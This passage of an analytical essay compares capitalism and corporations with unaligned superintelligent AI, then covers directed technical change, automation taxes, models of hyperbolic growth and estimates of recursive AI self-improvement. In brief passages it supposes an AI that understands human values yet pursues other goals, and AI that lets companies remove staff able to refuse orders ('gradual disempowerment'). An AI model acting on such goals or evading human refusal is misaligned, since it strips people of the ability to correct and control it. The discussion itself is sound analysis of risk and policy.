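| Need for people | Staff, managers and buyers | Workers and buyers | Perhaps very little |

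Speed matters because governments usually act after the damage has started. Stross noted that cars in the 1930s did not always have brakes on all four wheels, and that seat belts were not standard in the 1950s. Regulators had decades to catch up with cars, but they did worse with the web. A European rule that made websites warn users about tracking would have been useful in the mid-1990s, but it took effect in 2011, by which time companies had found other ways to track people. If a law took two years to pass, an AI that worked 100 times as fast as a person would do 200 years' work in that time.

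Capitalism's lack of unity protects people because its parts get in each other's way. A carmaker may want to hide a faulty brake, but an insurer wants to know about it, a newspaper can sell the story and a rival can advertise better brakes. Inside the company, an engineer may refuse to sign the safety report. Many copies of one AI system might also disagree, especially if they had different tasks, but they might all have a flaw or goal that no group of people would all share.

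Companies most resemble the AI that people fear in their ability to plan. Unlike a market, a company can notice that a parliament is about to regulate it and hire lobbyists. Stross gave the example of Ernest Marples, who as Britain's transport minister in the 1960s oversaw the closure of many railway lines while he owned shares in a company that built motorways. Companies can therefore resist correction to some extent, but they do it through politicians and officials, whom voters can remove and courts can punish. Companies' plans are also seldom much cleverer than their opponents'.

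Companies can improve their own design by reorganizing, buying better software and copying successful rivals, but they do so slowly. Many fail to improve at all and disappear. By Stross's figures, the typical lifespan of a company in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, fell from 60 years in the 1950s to less than 20. Companies also cannot make their employees' brains larger or duplicate their best engineer. An AI system that helped to design its successor would not face these limits, since its developers could run thousands of copies of the better version as soon as it existed. How quickly this could speed up progress depends on how hard further improvements are to find.

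The most important difference between capitalism and a superintelligent AI is probably that capitalism needs people. Shalizi wrote in *On Shoggothim* (2023) that markets, corporations and states "actually run on human beings", whereas language models only take in what human beings have written. A company needs workers, who can strike, leak documents or resign, and customers, who can go elsewhere. Stross thought this dependence was already weakening because companies were automating their work faster and faster. Companies could also come to need human customers less if they were run by machines and mostly traded with each other.

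### What the record of companies says about AI

Chiang concluded from the comparison that the fear of superintelligence reflects the people who have it more than it reflects AI. In his view, technology billionaires assume that a superintelligent AI would stop at nothing because they stop at nothing themselves. Alexander (2018), in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*, replied that a similarity between two things is not evidence that one of them cannot exist. A fusion power plant would work much like a star, but nobody concludes from this that engineers will never build one. He also pointed out that the fear did not begin with Silicon Valley billionaires. Bostrom was a philosopher at Oxford, and Yudkowsky's early work came before the technology industry took much interest in the subject.

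Alexander accepted the comparison itself. Facebook, he wrote, "knows" that people value friendships away from the screen, because it consists of people who know this, but it has no incentive to act on that knowledge. He expected that a superintelligence might similarly understand human values perfectly well and still pursue something else. Some of his readers objected that Chiang had meant to warn about capitalism, not to settle a question about AI. Alexander's reply does not refute the essay as a warning about capitalism. But Chiang also wrote that the fears about AI do not reflect a real threat, and he offered little evidence for this beyond the limits of AlphaGo Zero, a program that had taught itself the board game Go.

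The AI researcher Katja Grace has made a better argument from the same comparison. She thinks that if great ability combined with the wrong goals reliably led to catastrophe, corporations should have caused one by now, so their record is a reason to doubt the basic argument for AI risk. *Governments pose larger risks than corporations*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, responds that corporations are the wrong test because we should expect the most powerful organizations to be the most dangerous, and the governments of the United States and China are far more powerful than any company.

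The record of governments is much less reassuring. *AI as Social Technology* describes how provincial statistics in Maoist China exaggerated the harvests, the central authorities took grain based on those figures, and more than 30 million people starved. This could happen without any official wanting a famine. Humanity has survived every such disaster, so Grace is right that great power and bad goals do not automatically lead to extinction. But all these organizations needed millions of people to keep working for them, and most had rivals of similar strength. Humanity's survival so far is therefore weak evidence about a system that might have neither limit.

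### Three conclusions from one premise

Effective accelerationists can take comfort from the comparison, because if capitalism is a kind of unaligned superintelligence, people have lived with one for 300 years and become much richer. A faster version should then make them richer still. Amjad's remark that the machine "keeps giving" expresses this hope, whereas Land welcomes the process without expecting people to gain from it. But the hope depends on people continuing to gain for the same reasons as before. Over those 300 years, they gained in large part because companies had to pay them to work and persuade them to buy. We cannot infer from that record what happens when companies no longer have to do either.

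Someone who thinks of AI as a new kind of company may conclude that societies should regulate it as they regulate companies. Stross and Chiang were mainly concerned with companies themselves. Stross credited regulation with making cars much safer. Chiang complained that the internet was almost entirely unregulated, and he worried more about the market power of Google, Facebook and Amazon than about any future machine. He wanted companies to reconsider how they practise capitalism, without abandoning it. Extending company regulation to AI is practical because companies build the most advanced AI systems, so any law that can control a company can also control its AI for as long as the company can. But regulation already fails in ordinary industries. Stross described how companies can capture their regulators, since the people who understand a complicated industry well enough to regulate it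 have usually worked in it. He also said that true AIs could evolve too fast for the law to keep up.

If capitalism has been tolerable largely because companies are slow, divided and dependent on people, advanced AI could remove those limits. Even without an AI rebelling, a company might replace its staff one department at a time, saving money each time, until nobody was left who could refuse an order or tell a journalist about it. Researchers call a society-wide version of this "gradual disempowerment".

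Farrell and Shalizi would object that this argument treats AI as something with aims of its own. *AI as Social Technology* calls this a category error and argues that language models are closer to libraries or markets than to agents. The objection has become harder to sustain as companies train these models to carry out long tasks by themselves. It also matters less than it seems to, because the AI in the example of the company that replaces its staff doesn't need its own aims. The company already has an aim, and the AI only has to follow instructions more obediently than people would.

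A better objection is that human staff have often been a poor safeguard. Tobacco companies were staffed entirely by people, yet they denied that cigarettes cause cancer for decades after their own scientists had evidence of it. If employees rarely stop a company from doing harm, automating their jobs changes little, and the case for ordinary regulation is stronger. But employees may prevent a great deal of harm that nobody hears about, because the worst plans are rejected early. In that case, automation is more dangerous than the public record suggests. A government that is unsure which is true could apply product safety law to AI developers and also require companies to keep people in the jobs where a refusal matters most, such as approving safety reports.

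## The case that the direction of technology is a political choice

A company that replaces its staff with AI is responding to prices, and governments affect those prices through taxes, subsidies and their own purchases. In his theory of directed technological change, the economist Daron Acemoglu explains how prices, market size, taxes and other policies also determine which technologies people invent. Acemoglu teaches at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics for research on institutions and prosperity. Like Andreessen, he assumes that inventors mostly go where the profit is, but he concludes that a society can change what they work on by changing what is profitable.

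### How profit directs invention

*Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, 2002) describes two forces that can pull research in opposite directions. The price effect draws inventors towards tools for making expensive things, which favours whatever is scarce, while the market size effect draws them towards tools that many people can use, which favours whatever is plentiful. The theory also allows for the influence of past research. Engineers can build on earlier batteries, for example, so each invention tends to make the next one of its kind easier to find.

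Suppose inventors can make tools either for graduates or for other workers. The theory compares the two kinds of research with the formula

R = p^(1/β) × m × n^δ

where R is the return on research into graduates' tools, divided by the return on research into other workers' tools. The other letters also compare graduates with other workers: p is the price of what they produce, m is how many of them there are, and n is how many inventions already exist for them. β and δ are numbers between 0 and 1. A lower β makes research respond more strongly to prices, and a higher δ makes past inventions more useful for finding new ones. The formula leaves out differences in how hard the science is.

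Suppose β and δ are ½ and the two groups start out equal in every way, so that R is 1. If the number of graduates doubles, m becomes 2, but their products become cheaper. If the price falls by 20%, R is 0.8² × 2, or 1.28, and inventors turn to tools for graduates. If it falls by 40%, R is 0.72, and they turn away from those tools. The price falls less when buyers can easily switch from other workers' products to those of graduates, so the market size effect then outweighs the price effect.

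Past research can outweigh both forces. If four times as many inventions already exist for graduates, R doubles. A subsidy that gives one kind of technology an early lead can therefore influence research long after the subsidy ends. This process feeds on itself, like Land's runaway circuit, but it can run in more than one direction.

### How taxes can favour software

Suppose a firm needs to process its invoices. A worker costs 100, and software costs 105. If the government taxes labour at 25% and software at 5%, the firm pays 125 for the worker or about 110 for the software. It buys the software and saves about 15, although society has spent 105 on a job it could have done for 100. The firm gains only because it pays about 20 less in tax, which the government has to raise from someone else.

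Inventors follow that demand. With equal tax rates, a software developer would have to charge less than 100 to sell anything, but with these rates it can charge up to 119. A rival inventor might offer a tool that costs 5 and reduces the cost of the worker's time to 90. The total of 95 would be the lowest cost to society, but after tax the firm would pay about 118, so it would still buy the software. Research money then goes into replacing the worker, and each new program makes the next one easier to invent.

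The tax difference matters only when the costs are fairly close. If the software's price fell to 60, the firm would buy it under almost any tax system, and society would save 40. If AI keeps getting cheaper, taxes may affect when a firm automates a job more than whether it does.

In *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020), Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo estimated actual US tax rates and compared them with the rates that would raise the same revenue with the least harm to society.

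| Tax on | Estimated rate | Best rate in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Labour, 2010s | 25.5% | 18.2% |
| Software and equipment, 2000 | about 20% | |
| Software and equipment, 2010s | about 10% | 26.7% |
| Software and equipment, after the 2017 tax reform | about 5% | |

The tax rate on labour rises to 33.5% if it includes the welfare benefits that people lose when they take a job. About half of the fall in the rate on software and equipment came from more generous depreciation rules, which let firms deduct the cost of a machine from their taxable profits sooner. The 2017 reform allowed them to deduct the full cost immediately. Congress let this allowance shrink from 2023 and restored it in 2025.

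These rates apply to different amounts, so they cannot be used directly in the invoice example. The labour rate is a share of the full cost of employing someone. If what a worker receives is worth 100, a rate of 25.5% means that the employer pays 134. The software rate applies only to the owner's return after allowing for wear and tear. Software loses about 23% of its value each year, so most of the yearly cost of using it is the cost of replacing it, and a 5% tax on the return adds less than 1% to the total. The real difference is therefore larger than in the example. But by the same arithmetic, the fall in the software rate from 20% to 5% made software only about 3% cheaper to use, so most of the tilt comes from the tax on labour.

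The argument for discouraging some automation depends on what Acemoglu and colleagues call "so-so automation". A firm first automates the tasks where machines save the most money, and stops where a machine costs about as much as a person. If a tax prevents the last few tasks from being automated, the firm loses very little. But people who lose their jobs often earn less for the rest of their careers. Their paper uses a figure of 15% for this loss, from the middle of a range of 5–25% in earlier studies.

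In the model, moving from the tax rates of the 2010s to the best ones raises employment by 4%. If Congress could not make that change, it could impose an extra automation tax of about 10%, so that firms would replace workers only where this cut costs by more than 10%. This would raise employment by 1.1% but reduce output by 0.1%. The overall benefit is equivalent to 0.38% more consumption with the best taxes and 0.09% with the automation tax. An effective accelerationist could fairly call these gains small for a major reform. However, the figures exclude effects on what people invent, which could matter much more over several decades.

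### Whether the tax system is really biased

Free-market organizations dispute the argument. Tax Foundation's *Increasing the Tax Burden on Automation Hurts Workers* uses the example of supermarket self-checkout machines to object that the argument leaves out what cashiers can produce once they are free to do other work. The 15% figure partly answers this, because it comes from studies of what people earned after losing their jobs. The technology think tank ITIF's *How MIT's Work of the Future Project Gets It Wrong* (2020) rejects the comparison of tax rates and argues that higher taxes on machinery would reduce wage growth. This is a serious objection when machines make workers more productive. For example, a carpenter earns more with a power saw than with a handsaw, so a tax on power saws would hurt her.

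In a comment published with the 2020 paper, the economist Eric Zwick described evidence that supports this objection. When the United States allowed faster depreciation, firms that bought more equipment also paid more in wages, and local employment stayed the same or rose. But in one study, the firms that bought more equipment employed more skilled workers and fewer unskilled ones. Zwick also pointed out that faster depreciation changes only the timing of firms' deductions, so it is worth little when interest rates are low.

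The most important disagreement is about how people respond to taxes on capital. The best tax rate is low for anything whose supply shrinks quickly when taxed. Acemoglu and colleagues assumed that the supply of capital falls by 0.65% if owners keep 1% less of their return. Zwick cited estimates of 6–14%. Suppose the tax on returns rises from 10% to 20%, so that owners keep 80% of their return instead of 90%. The supply of capital falls by about 7% under the first assumption, but by half under the lowest of Zwick's estimates. If Zwick's estimates are right, low taxes on software would be sensible and would also benefit workers who use it.

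The paper's conclusion holds under an assumption of 1%, but not under one anywhere near 6%. Zwick thought the evidence that a bias exists was stronger than the evidence for its size. Replacing taxes on labour would also require a large increase in other taxes. In the model, labour receives 56% of income and capital only 26% after depreciation, so cutting the tax on labour by 1 percentage point requires raising the tax on capital by more than 2 points.

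### Evidence from drugs and cars

It is hard to test whether large markets attract inventors, because good inventions also create large markets. Acemoglu and Linn (2004), in *Market Size in Innovation*, solved this problem by using the ageing of the American baby boomers. They worked out which age groups used each kind of drug, then calculated how much its market would have changed because of changes in the number and incomes of people in each age group alone. Over 30 years, markets shrank for drugs used mostly by the young and grew for those used mostly by the middle-aged. Drug companies had not caused these shifts, so any change in the number of new drugs was probably a response to them.

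A 1% increase in this potential market led to about 4% more new drugs, excluding generics, and 4–6% more drugs with an active ingredient new to the United States. These large effects are more plausible because Acemoglu and Linn also found that a 1% larger potential market went with about 4% higher actual sales. The number of new drugs therefore rose roughly in proportion to sales. Drugs with new ingredients responded most strongly to the size of the market at the time of approval and five years later. Since a drug usually takes 10–15 years to develop, companies seem to have anticipated the population change long before it happened.

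A later paper, *Market size and pharmaceutical innovation* (Dubois, de Mouzon and colleagues, 2015), used newer data and methods and estimated a much weaker response, with a 10% larger expected market leading to only about 2.3% more innovation. On average, it takes an extra $2.5 billion in revenue to produce one more new drug. Both studies found that companies develop more drugs for larger markets, but the later one implies that a government would have to spend a lot to change what they develop.

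Government policy, like an ageing population, has changed the size of markets. Acemoglu and Linn cite the economist Amy Finkelstein's study of three American decisions that made vaccines more profitable. In 1986 the government created a fund to insure manufacturers of some vaccines against lawsuits. In 1991 health officials recommended that all infants receive the hepatitis B vaccine, and in 1993 the public health insurer Medicare began to pay for flu vaccinations. After these changes, companies started significantly more clinical trials of new vaccines against the same diseases.

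Energy prices can also redirect invention. Between 1960 and 1980, the typical air conditioner sold by the American retailer Sears became much cheaper but hardly more efficient. During the 1980s, its price changed little but its efficiency improved a great deal. The economists who studied this shift attributed it to more expensive energy.

In *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change* (2016), Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues tested the theory on carmakers with patents from 80 countries. They counted patents for electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles as clean and those for combustion engines as dirty. Hémous, one of the economists, explains in the lecture slides *Green Innovation* (2024) that a carmaker that sells mainly where petrol is expensive faces a higher average fuel price than one that sells mainly where it is cheap. The economists could therefore calculate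 a separate fuel price for each company and compare it with the company's patents between 1978 and 2005.

Aghion and colleagues found that carmakers facing higher fuel prices, including tax, produced more clean patents and fewer dirty ones. Companies and countries with a history of dirty inventions tended to continue with them, as the theory predicts. A tax on petrol can therefore redirect research without any official choosing between batteries and hydrogen. This matters for Hayek's objection to planning, because engineers and drivers still decide how to save fuel. But patents are a better measure of attempts to invent than of success, and many of those in the study may never have been used in cars on the road.

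### Proposals to redirect AI

Acemoglu and his fellow Nobel laureate Simon Johnson applied this way of thinking to AI in their book *Power and Progress* (2023). They argue against what they call the productivity bandwagon, the belief that technology that raises output will eventually raise wages. Andreessen's upward spiral depends on something like this belief, because he assumes new demand will create new work for people. Acemoglu and Johnson think wages rise only if technology gives workers useful new things to do and workers have enough power to claim a share of the gains.

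Acemoglu and Johnson think too much AI research tries to imitate people and too little tries to make them more capable. For example, a company could sell schools software that marks essays instead of the teacher, or software that shows the teacher which step of long division each pupil has misunderstood. Acemoglu and Johnson want governments to tax labour and machines more equally, subsidize technology that helps workers, and break up the largest technology companies.

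Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, in *Steering Technological Progress*, ask when steering technology is better than letting it develop freely and compensating the people who lose. They conclude that steering is most useful when the welfare system works badly. If taxes and benefits could compensate everyone at no cost, a government could simply favour the technologies that produce the most. But they argue that as advanced AI enables machines to do most work, keeping up the demand for labour becomes more expensive, and that beyond some point it is better to share the income the machines produce.

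Recent proposals differ in how precisely they target technology. In October 2025, a report by Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a "robot tax" on large companies that replace workers with machines. Acemoglu and colleagues had rejected a uniform tax of that kind. They proposed taxing automation only in tasks that people still do about as well as machines, and thought the government should often subsidize machines for tasks that machines do much better. In *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Acemoglu, Johnson and David Autor define pro-worker AI as AI that makes human skills and expertise more valuable. They consider the clearest example to be technologies that create new tasks for people.

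Redirecting AI may be harder than redirecting cars or drugs. A battery cannot become a petrol engine, but a law firm can use the same language model to help its junior lawyers or to replace them. Public money for models that understand contracts would improve both uses. A government might have more influence over the products that companies build on these models and how firms use them. For example, it could pay for software that helps nurses diagnose patients, or change the taxes that affect how many nurses a hospital hires.

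### Foresight, lobbying and foreign competition

Officials may not be able to tell in advance which technologies will help workers. Lawrence Katz, who also commented on the 2020 paper, used driverless lorries as an example. They would put many long-distance drivers out of work and might save little money, which would make them so-so automation. But they could also make transport so much faster or cheaper that local producers could sell fresh food and craft goods across the country, which would create work in warehouses and short-distance delivery. A tax on the lorries to protect the drivers might therefore prevent more jobs than it saved.

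This is a version of the knowledge problem, and it is a strong objection to a tax that depends on which tasks a machine takes over. It hardly applies to making tax rates more equal. Officials who change the general rates on labour and software do not need to know about particular machines, such as lorries. They do need an estimate of how workers and owners of capital respond to taxes. That estimate is difficult to make, but they already rely on one when they set the present rates. A government that taxes firms more for employing a person than for using a machine already influences the choice between them.

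A government can also reward results without choosing a method. If it promises to buy a vaccine that works, it does not need to know which laboratory will succeed. Such a promise would be harder to write for AI that helps workers. Doctors can test whether a vaccine prevents a disease, but new software may take ten years to affect nurses' pay, and any change in pay may have several causes.

The danger of capture is that an industry gains control of the policy meant to govern it. The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often seek regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Suppose a subsidy for worker-friendly AI pays five companies 20 million each and costs 100 million taxpayers 1 each. Each company has a good reason to hire lobbyists to defend the subsidy, but taxpayers have little reason to fight it to save 1 each. The companies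 would also describe their existing products as assistants for workers. Andreessen argued in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) that some AI executives who call for regulation hope it will protect them from start-ups and open-source competitors.

Lobbyists already influence the tax system, so the risk of capture is not a reason to leave it as it is. Katz mentioned that companies may have lobbied for the tax advantages of capital. Capture is mainly a reason to prefer simple rules. Zwick described consultants who help companies relabel parts of a new building as equipment, which qualifies for faster depreciation. These consultants have a professional society with a code of ethics. An automation tax would give them far more work than a single rate for all software would, because the same program may replace one employee and assist another.

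Foreign competition is a problem even for simple rules. Katz cited research on France which found that automation increased employment in industries that faced international competition, but not in others. If a French factory cannot automate and a German one can, the French workers may lose their jobs anyway. A higher tax on capital could also lead investors to build their next factory elsewhere. These objections apply less to supermarkets and hospitals, which mostly serve people who live nearby. Cutting taxes on labour would make a country's exporters more competitive, provided that it could replace the lost revenue by taxing something that cannot easily move abroad, such as land.

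Removing the tax difference would not undo its past effects on research. Acemoglu and colleagues argue that if past policy has already led inventors too far towards automation, correct taxes on labour and capital are no longer enough. New taxes can change which products sell, but not how many inventions of each kind already exist. Inventors also receive only part of the value they create, so they have too little reason to leave a familiar line of research for one that would benefit society more. The government should therefore subsidize inventions that create new tasks for people and temporarily discourage research on automation.

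To do this well, officials would need to know which inventions would create new tasks. They would also need to know how far past taxes had distorted research, which the paper did not estimate. The objections about foresight and capture are therefore strongest against the subsidies that Acemoglu's own theory recommends for undoing the effects of past taxes, and fairly weak against equal taxes.

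## Whether the loop really speeds itself up

Taxes and subsidies can change what people invent, but much of the e/acc case depends on how fast they invent it. Andreessen described Kurzweil's Law of Accelerating Returns as saying that technological advances tend to feed on themselves, "increasing the rate of further advance". He wanted to use this feedback to drive intelligence and energy "to infinity".

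A process can feed on itself without its growth rate rising. In a savings account at 3% interest, each year's interest earns interest the next year, but the balance always takes about 23 years to double. This is exponential growth, in which the growth rate stays constant. Kurzweil's law requires the rate itself to rise, as if the bank paid a higher interest rate on larger balances. Each doubling would then take less time than the one before, which is called hyperbolic growth.

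### The growth equation

Economists often study this question with an equation that Charles Jones proposed in the 1990s:

new ideas per year = c × R^λ × A^φ

A is the stock of existing ideas, measured by how productive they make people, R is research effort, and c is a constant. The exponent λ shows how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers find twice as many ideas, and if it is lower, they partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent φ shows how existing ideas affect the search for new ones. It is positive if old ideas help, as the microscope helped biologists, and negative if people have already found the easy ideas.

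Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of A, c × R^λ × A^(φ−1). If research effort stays constant, each doubling of A takes 2^(1−φ) times as long as the one before. The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes 20 years.

| φ | First doubling | Second | Third | Kind of growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 years | 40 years | 80 years | Slowing |
| ½ | 20 years | 28 years | 40 years | Slowing |
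| 1 | 20 years | 20 years | 20 years | Exponential |
| 2 | 20 years | 10 years | 5 years | Hyperbolic |

Technology builds on earlier technology in the last three rows, but only the last row fits Kurzweil's law.

In practice, research effort grows. If it grows at a steady rate n and φ is below 1, the growth rate of ideas settles at λn ÷ (1 − φ). For example, if λ is 1, φ is ½ and effort grows by 1% a year, ideas grow by 2% a year for as long as effort keeps growing. Growth can also accelerate when φ is below 1 if new ideas lead to enough extra research. In this example, each doubling of the stock of ideas would have to raise research effort by more than 41%.

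The loop of profits, research and new products may not speed up through profits alone. Suppose a country spends 3% of its income on research, and new technology doubles everyone's output. The research budget doubles, but so do researchers' salaries, so the money pays for about as many researchers as before. To accelerate, the loop needs many more researchers, or machines that can do their work.

### Why nothing reaches infinity

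The simplest equation for hyperbolic growth is dx/dt = kx², where x could be the size of an economy. Its solution is

x = x₀ ÷ (1 − kx₀t)

where x₀ is the size at the start and t is the time in years. If the economy starts at 1 and first doubles in 20 years, k is 1/40. The economy reaches 2 in year 20, 4 in year 30 and 8 in year 35. In year 40 the formula divides by zero. Two weeks earlier, the economy would be about 1,000 times its original size and would need only a week to double again.

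The equation must stop describing the economy before year 40, because nobody can build a power station in a week. It assumes that growth depends only on the size of the economy. That may be a good approximation while the economy takes decades to double, but when it doubles in months, construction times and shortages of materials matter more. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, adds that such equations treat innovation as an endless series of tiny steps that spread around the world instantly. When he included natural resources that growth uses up in one of his simulations, the simulated economy exploded and then collapsed.

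A forecast of infinite growth therefore shows that a model is missing something that will soon matter, but not whether growth will level off, crash or first become very fast. In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues projected, evidently as a joke, that world population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020.

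### Ten thousand years of growth

*Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993) suggests why growth might have been hyperbolic for most of history. More people have more ideas, and once someone has an idea, everyone can use it. Better technology then feeds more people, who have more ideas in turn. If population always rises until food runs short, its growth rate should be proportional to its size, which again gives dx/dt = kx².

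| Year | World population | Yearly growth until the next estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 5000 BC | 5 million | 0.03% |
| AD 1 | 170 million | 0.06% |
| 1700 | 610 million | 0.33% |
| 1900 | 1,625 million | 0.83% |
| 1960 | 3,019 million | 2.0% |
| 1980 | 4,450 million | 1.8% |

In the figures Kremer used, population rose about fivefold between 1700 and 1960 and its growth rate rose about sixfold, which is close to his prediction. He also found that among societies with no contact with each other, those that started with more people had faster growth in technology and population. His simple model assumes that φ is 1, but even if φ is 0, growth still speeds up as population rises, though less sharply.

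Roodman studied the value of everything the world produces, which he estimated at $1.6 billion in 10,000 BC and about $74 trillion in 2019, in 1990 dollars. He fitted a model that allows for random events such as plagues and wars. In a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, he estimated that the growth rate rises with about the 0.55th power of output, so each doubling takes about two-thirds as long as the last. Projected forward, the model shows output reaching infinity in 2047, give or take 16 years.

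Growth has been slower than this since the 1960s. Alexander dated the break to 1960 in his blog post *1960: The Year The Singularity Was Cancelled*. Roodman found that output since 1990 has been lower than his model predicts from earlier history, while output in the nineteenth century was unusually high. The model therefore captures the general acceleration but not the Industrial Revolution or the recent past.

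The most likely explanation for the slowdown is that richer people began to have fewer children. Greater output then no longer led to a larger population, and so to more potential inventors. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, argues that this change can explain both 10,000 years of acceleration and the roughly constant growth in income per person in the most advanced economies over the past 150 years. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* similarly argues that if ideas get harder to find, steady growth needs an exponentially growing population, and growth can accelerate only if output also adds people.

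The ancient population figures are too unreliable to prove much. Kremer and many others took theirs mainly from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who half-jokingly admitted that they sometimes made numbers up. The historian Bret Devereaux, in *Collections* (2023), a post on ancient demography, describes books like this as "mostly built on sand". Ben Garfinkel, in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), traced Kremer's estimates for 10,000 BC through 400 BC to what seems to be a single speculative paragraph. He concluded that a one-off jump around the Industrial Revolution fits the evidence at least as well as a long hyperbolic trend.

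A fairly small error in the population estimates could reverse the trend. In Kremer's figures, population grew by an average of 0.037% a year from 10,000 BC to AD 1 and by 0.061% a year from then until 1500. If the population in AD 1 was 50% larger than estimated, the rates become 0.042% and 0.034%, which means growth slowed.

In a reply to Garfinkel, the AI researcher Paul Christiano accepted that these data are very uncertain, but argued that continuous acceleration is still the simpler theory and fits the more reliable data since 1500. Roodman agreed with most of this, but he was open to the idea that growth has sped up in separate bursts, and pointed out that this would not rule out another burst. Both sides accept that growth accelerated around the Industrial Revolution, so their dispute has limited bearing on e/acc. If the acceleration depended on population, we can infer little from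 it about a world where population growth is slowing, unless machines can replace the missing researchers.

### Ideas that cost more to find

Evidence from modern industry suggests that φ is below 1. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) compared growth in several industries with the number of researchers behind it. Its best-known example is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of components on a chip about every two years. Maintaining that pace takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017), which covered an earlier version of the research, reported that output per chip researcher fell by about 6.8% a year.

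Progress in chips was exponential only because companies kept hiring, and it would have slowed if they had stopped. This fits poorly with Kurzweil's law, since chips have long been the favourite example of accelerating technology.

But the same figures suggest that a fairly weak loop could have sped up chip progress. A doubling every two years means growth of about 35% a year (compounded continuously), and research effort had to grow by 6.8% a year to sustain it. If λ is 1, φ is therefore about 0.8. If each 1% improvement in chips had raised research effort by more than about 0.2% without extra hiring, progress would have accelerated. Better chips help engineers design the next ones, but evidently not by that much. An AI system that does research could have a much stronger effect.

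In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus, the source of Andreessen's 2% figure, tested whether computing had begun to speed up economic growth. He argued that acceleration depends mostly on how easily information and computers can replace other inputs. If they could replace almost everything, productivity should grow faster and faster, and the owners of capital should receive a rising share of income. Capital's share had risen, but productivity growth had not accelerated, and Nordhaus concluded that a singularity was not near. His data came from before AI systems could do research, so they can't show how those systems will affect growth.

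### AI that does research

AI could restore the loop that falling birth rates broke. If better AI does more research and the research produces better AI, the number of researchers no longer depends on how many children people have. Many people call this recursive self-improvement, but METR (2026), which measures what AI systems can do, notes that they mean different things by it. Some use the term for any case where AI helps to improve AI. Others reserve it for an AI that improves itself without people, or for a loop strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, which is the only one of these meanings that amounts to Kurzweil's law.

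Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published internal figures in *When AI builds itself* in June 2026. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its software in May 2026, compared with a few per cent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic acknowledged that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since more code is not necessarily better code. When 130 research staff estimated how much AI increased their output, the median answer was about fourfold, though Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower.

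Even a true eightfold gain in coding speed would not make research eight times as fast. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, four for writing code and six for running experiments. If AI makes the coding eight times as fast, the project still takes six and a half weeks.

Anthropic also reports results on AI research itself. It gives each new model some code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run faster. In May 2025 its best model sped up the code threefold on average, and in April 2026 another model sped it up about 52-fold. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach fourfold. In another test, AI agents worked on how a weaker model could supervise a stronger one. They recovered 97% of the performance that weak supervision loses, while two human researchers recovered 23% in about a week. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the solution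 did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

AI does worse when people have already made the easy improvements. METR tested six models on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans*, each further 1% speed-up took contestants about 16 hours of work, which METR valued at about $2,500. Each model could spend up to $10,000, enough to pay people for a speed-up of about 4%, but made only small contributions. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such an agent to a robot that helps pick apples but takes only the low-hanging ones. This would explain how AI could be superhuman in Anthropic's test and still contribute little to the speedrun.

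Choosing what to study may be harder to automate. Anthropic looked at 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour and asked its models what to do next. Another model, which could see how the session turned out, compared each suggestion with the researcher's choice. It rated the suggestion better 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% of the time for a model from April 2026. The test shows that the models improved, but not whether they choose better than people in general, because Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the human choice was poor.

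### How strong the AI loop is

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates how close AI research is to accelerating by itself, meaning that progress would speed up even if AI companies stopped adding staff and computing power. The paper multiplies three quantities, and the loop is strong enough for this if the result is more than 1.

The first quantity is the return to research. Between about 2022 and 2025, leading AI companies roughly tripled their research effort each year. Better methods also cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability to about a third each year, so efficiency tripled as well. Since both grew at the same rate, the return is 1.

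The second is how much a better model adds to research effort, and the third is how much greater efficiency improves the model. Cunningham and colleagues score models with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI calculates from many tests. From past models, they estimate that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points.

With a return of 1, progress slows unless research effort doubles each time efficiency doubles. Those 4.5 points must therefore double research effort by themselves, which is about 15% per point. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to the newer model would have to make the company's research about 15% more productive.

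The best available estimate is that each point added to a model's score raised productivity by about 9%. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than a model from February 2025, when AI had no clear benefit for programmers, and the estimate assumes that the fourfold gain Anthropic's staff reported is correct. At that rate, doubling efficiency increases research effort by less than half, so the loop would slow down without more staff or chips.

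This estimate is probably too high, because it relies on the staff's answers being accurate and counts a gain in human work as a gain in all research. A METR survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of only 1.4-fold to twofold. In a 2025 study, AI tools made experienced programmers slower.

But the threshold is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of how fast efficiency improves. The table shows the threshold for each one, with the growth of research effort and the other figures held constant.

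| Yearly gain in efficiency | Extra research effort needed per point |
|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 18% |
| 3-fold | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 13% |
| 10-fold | 7% |

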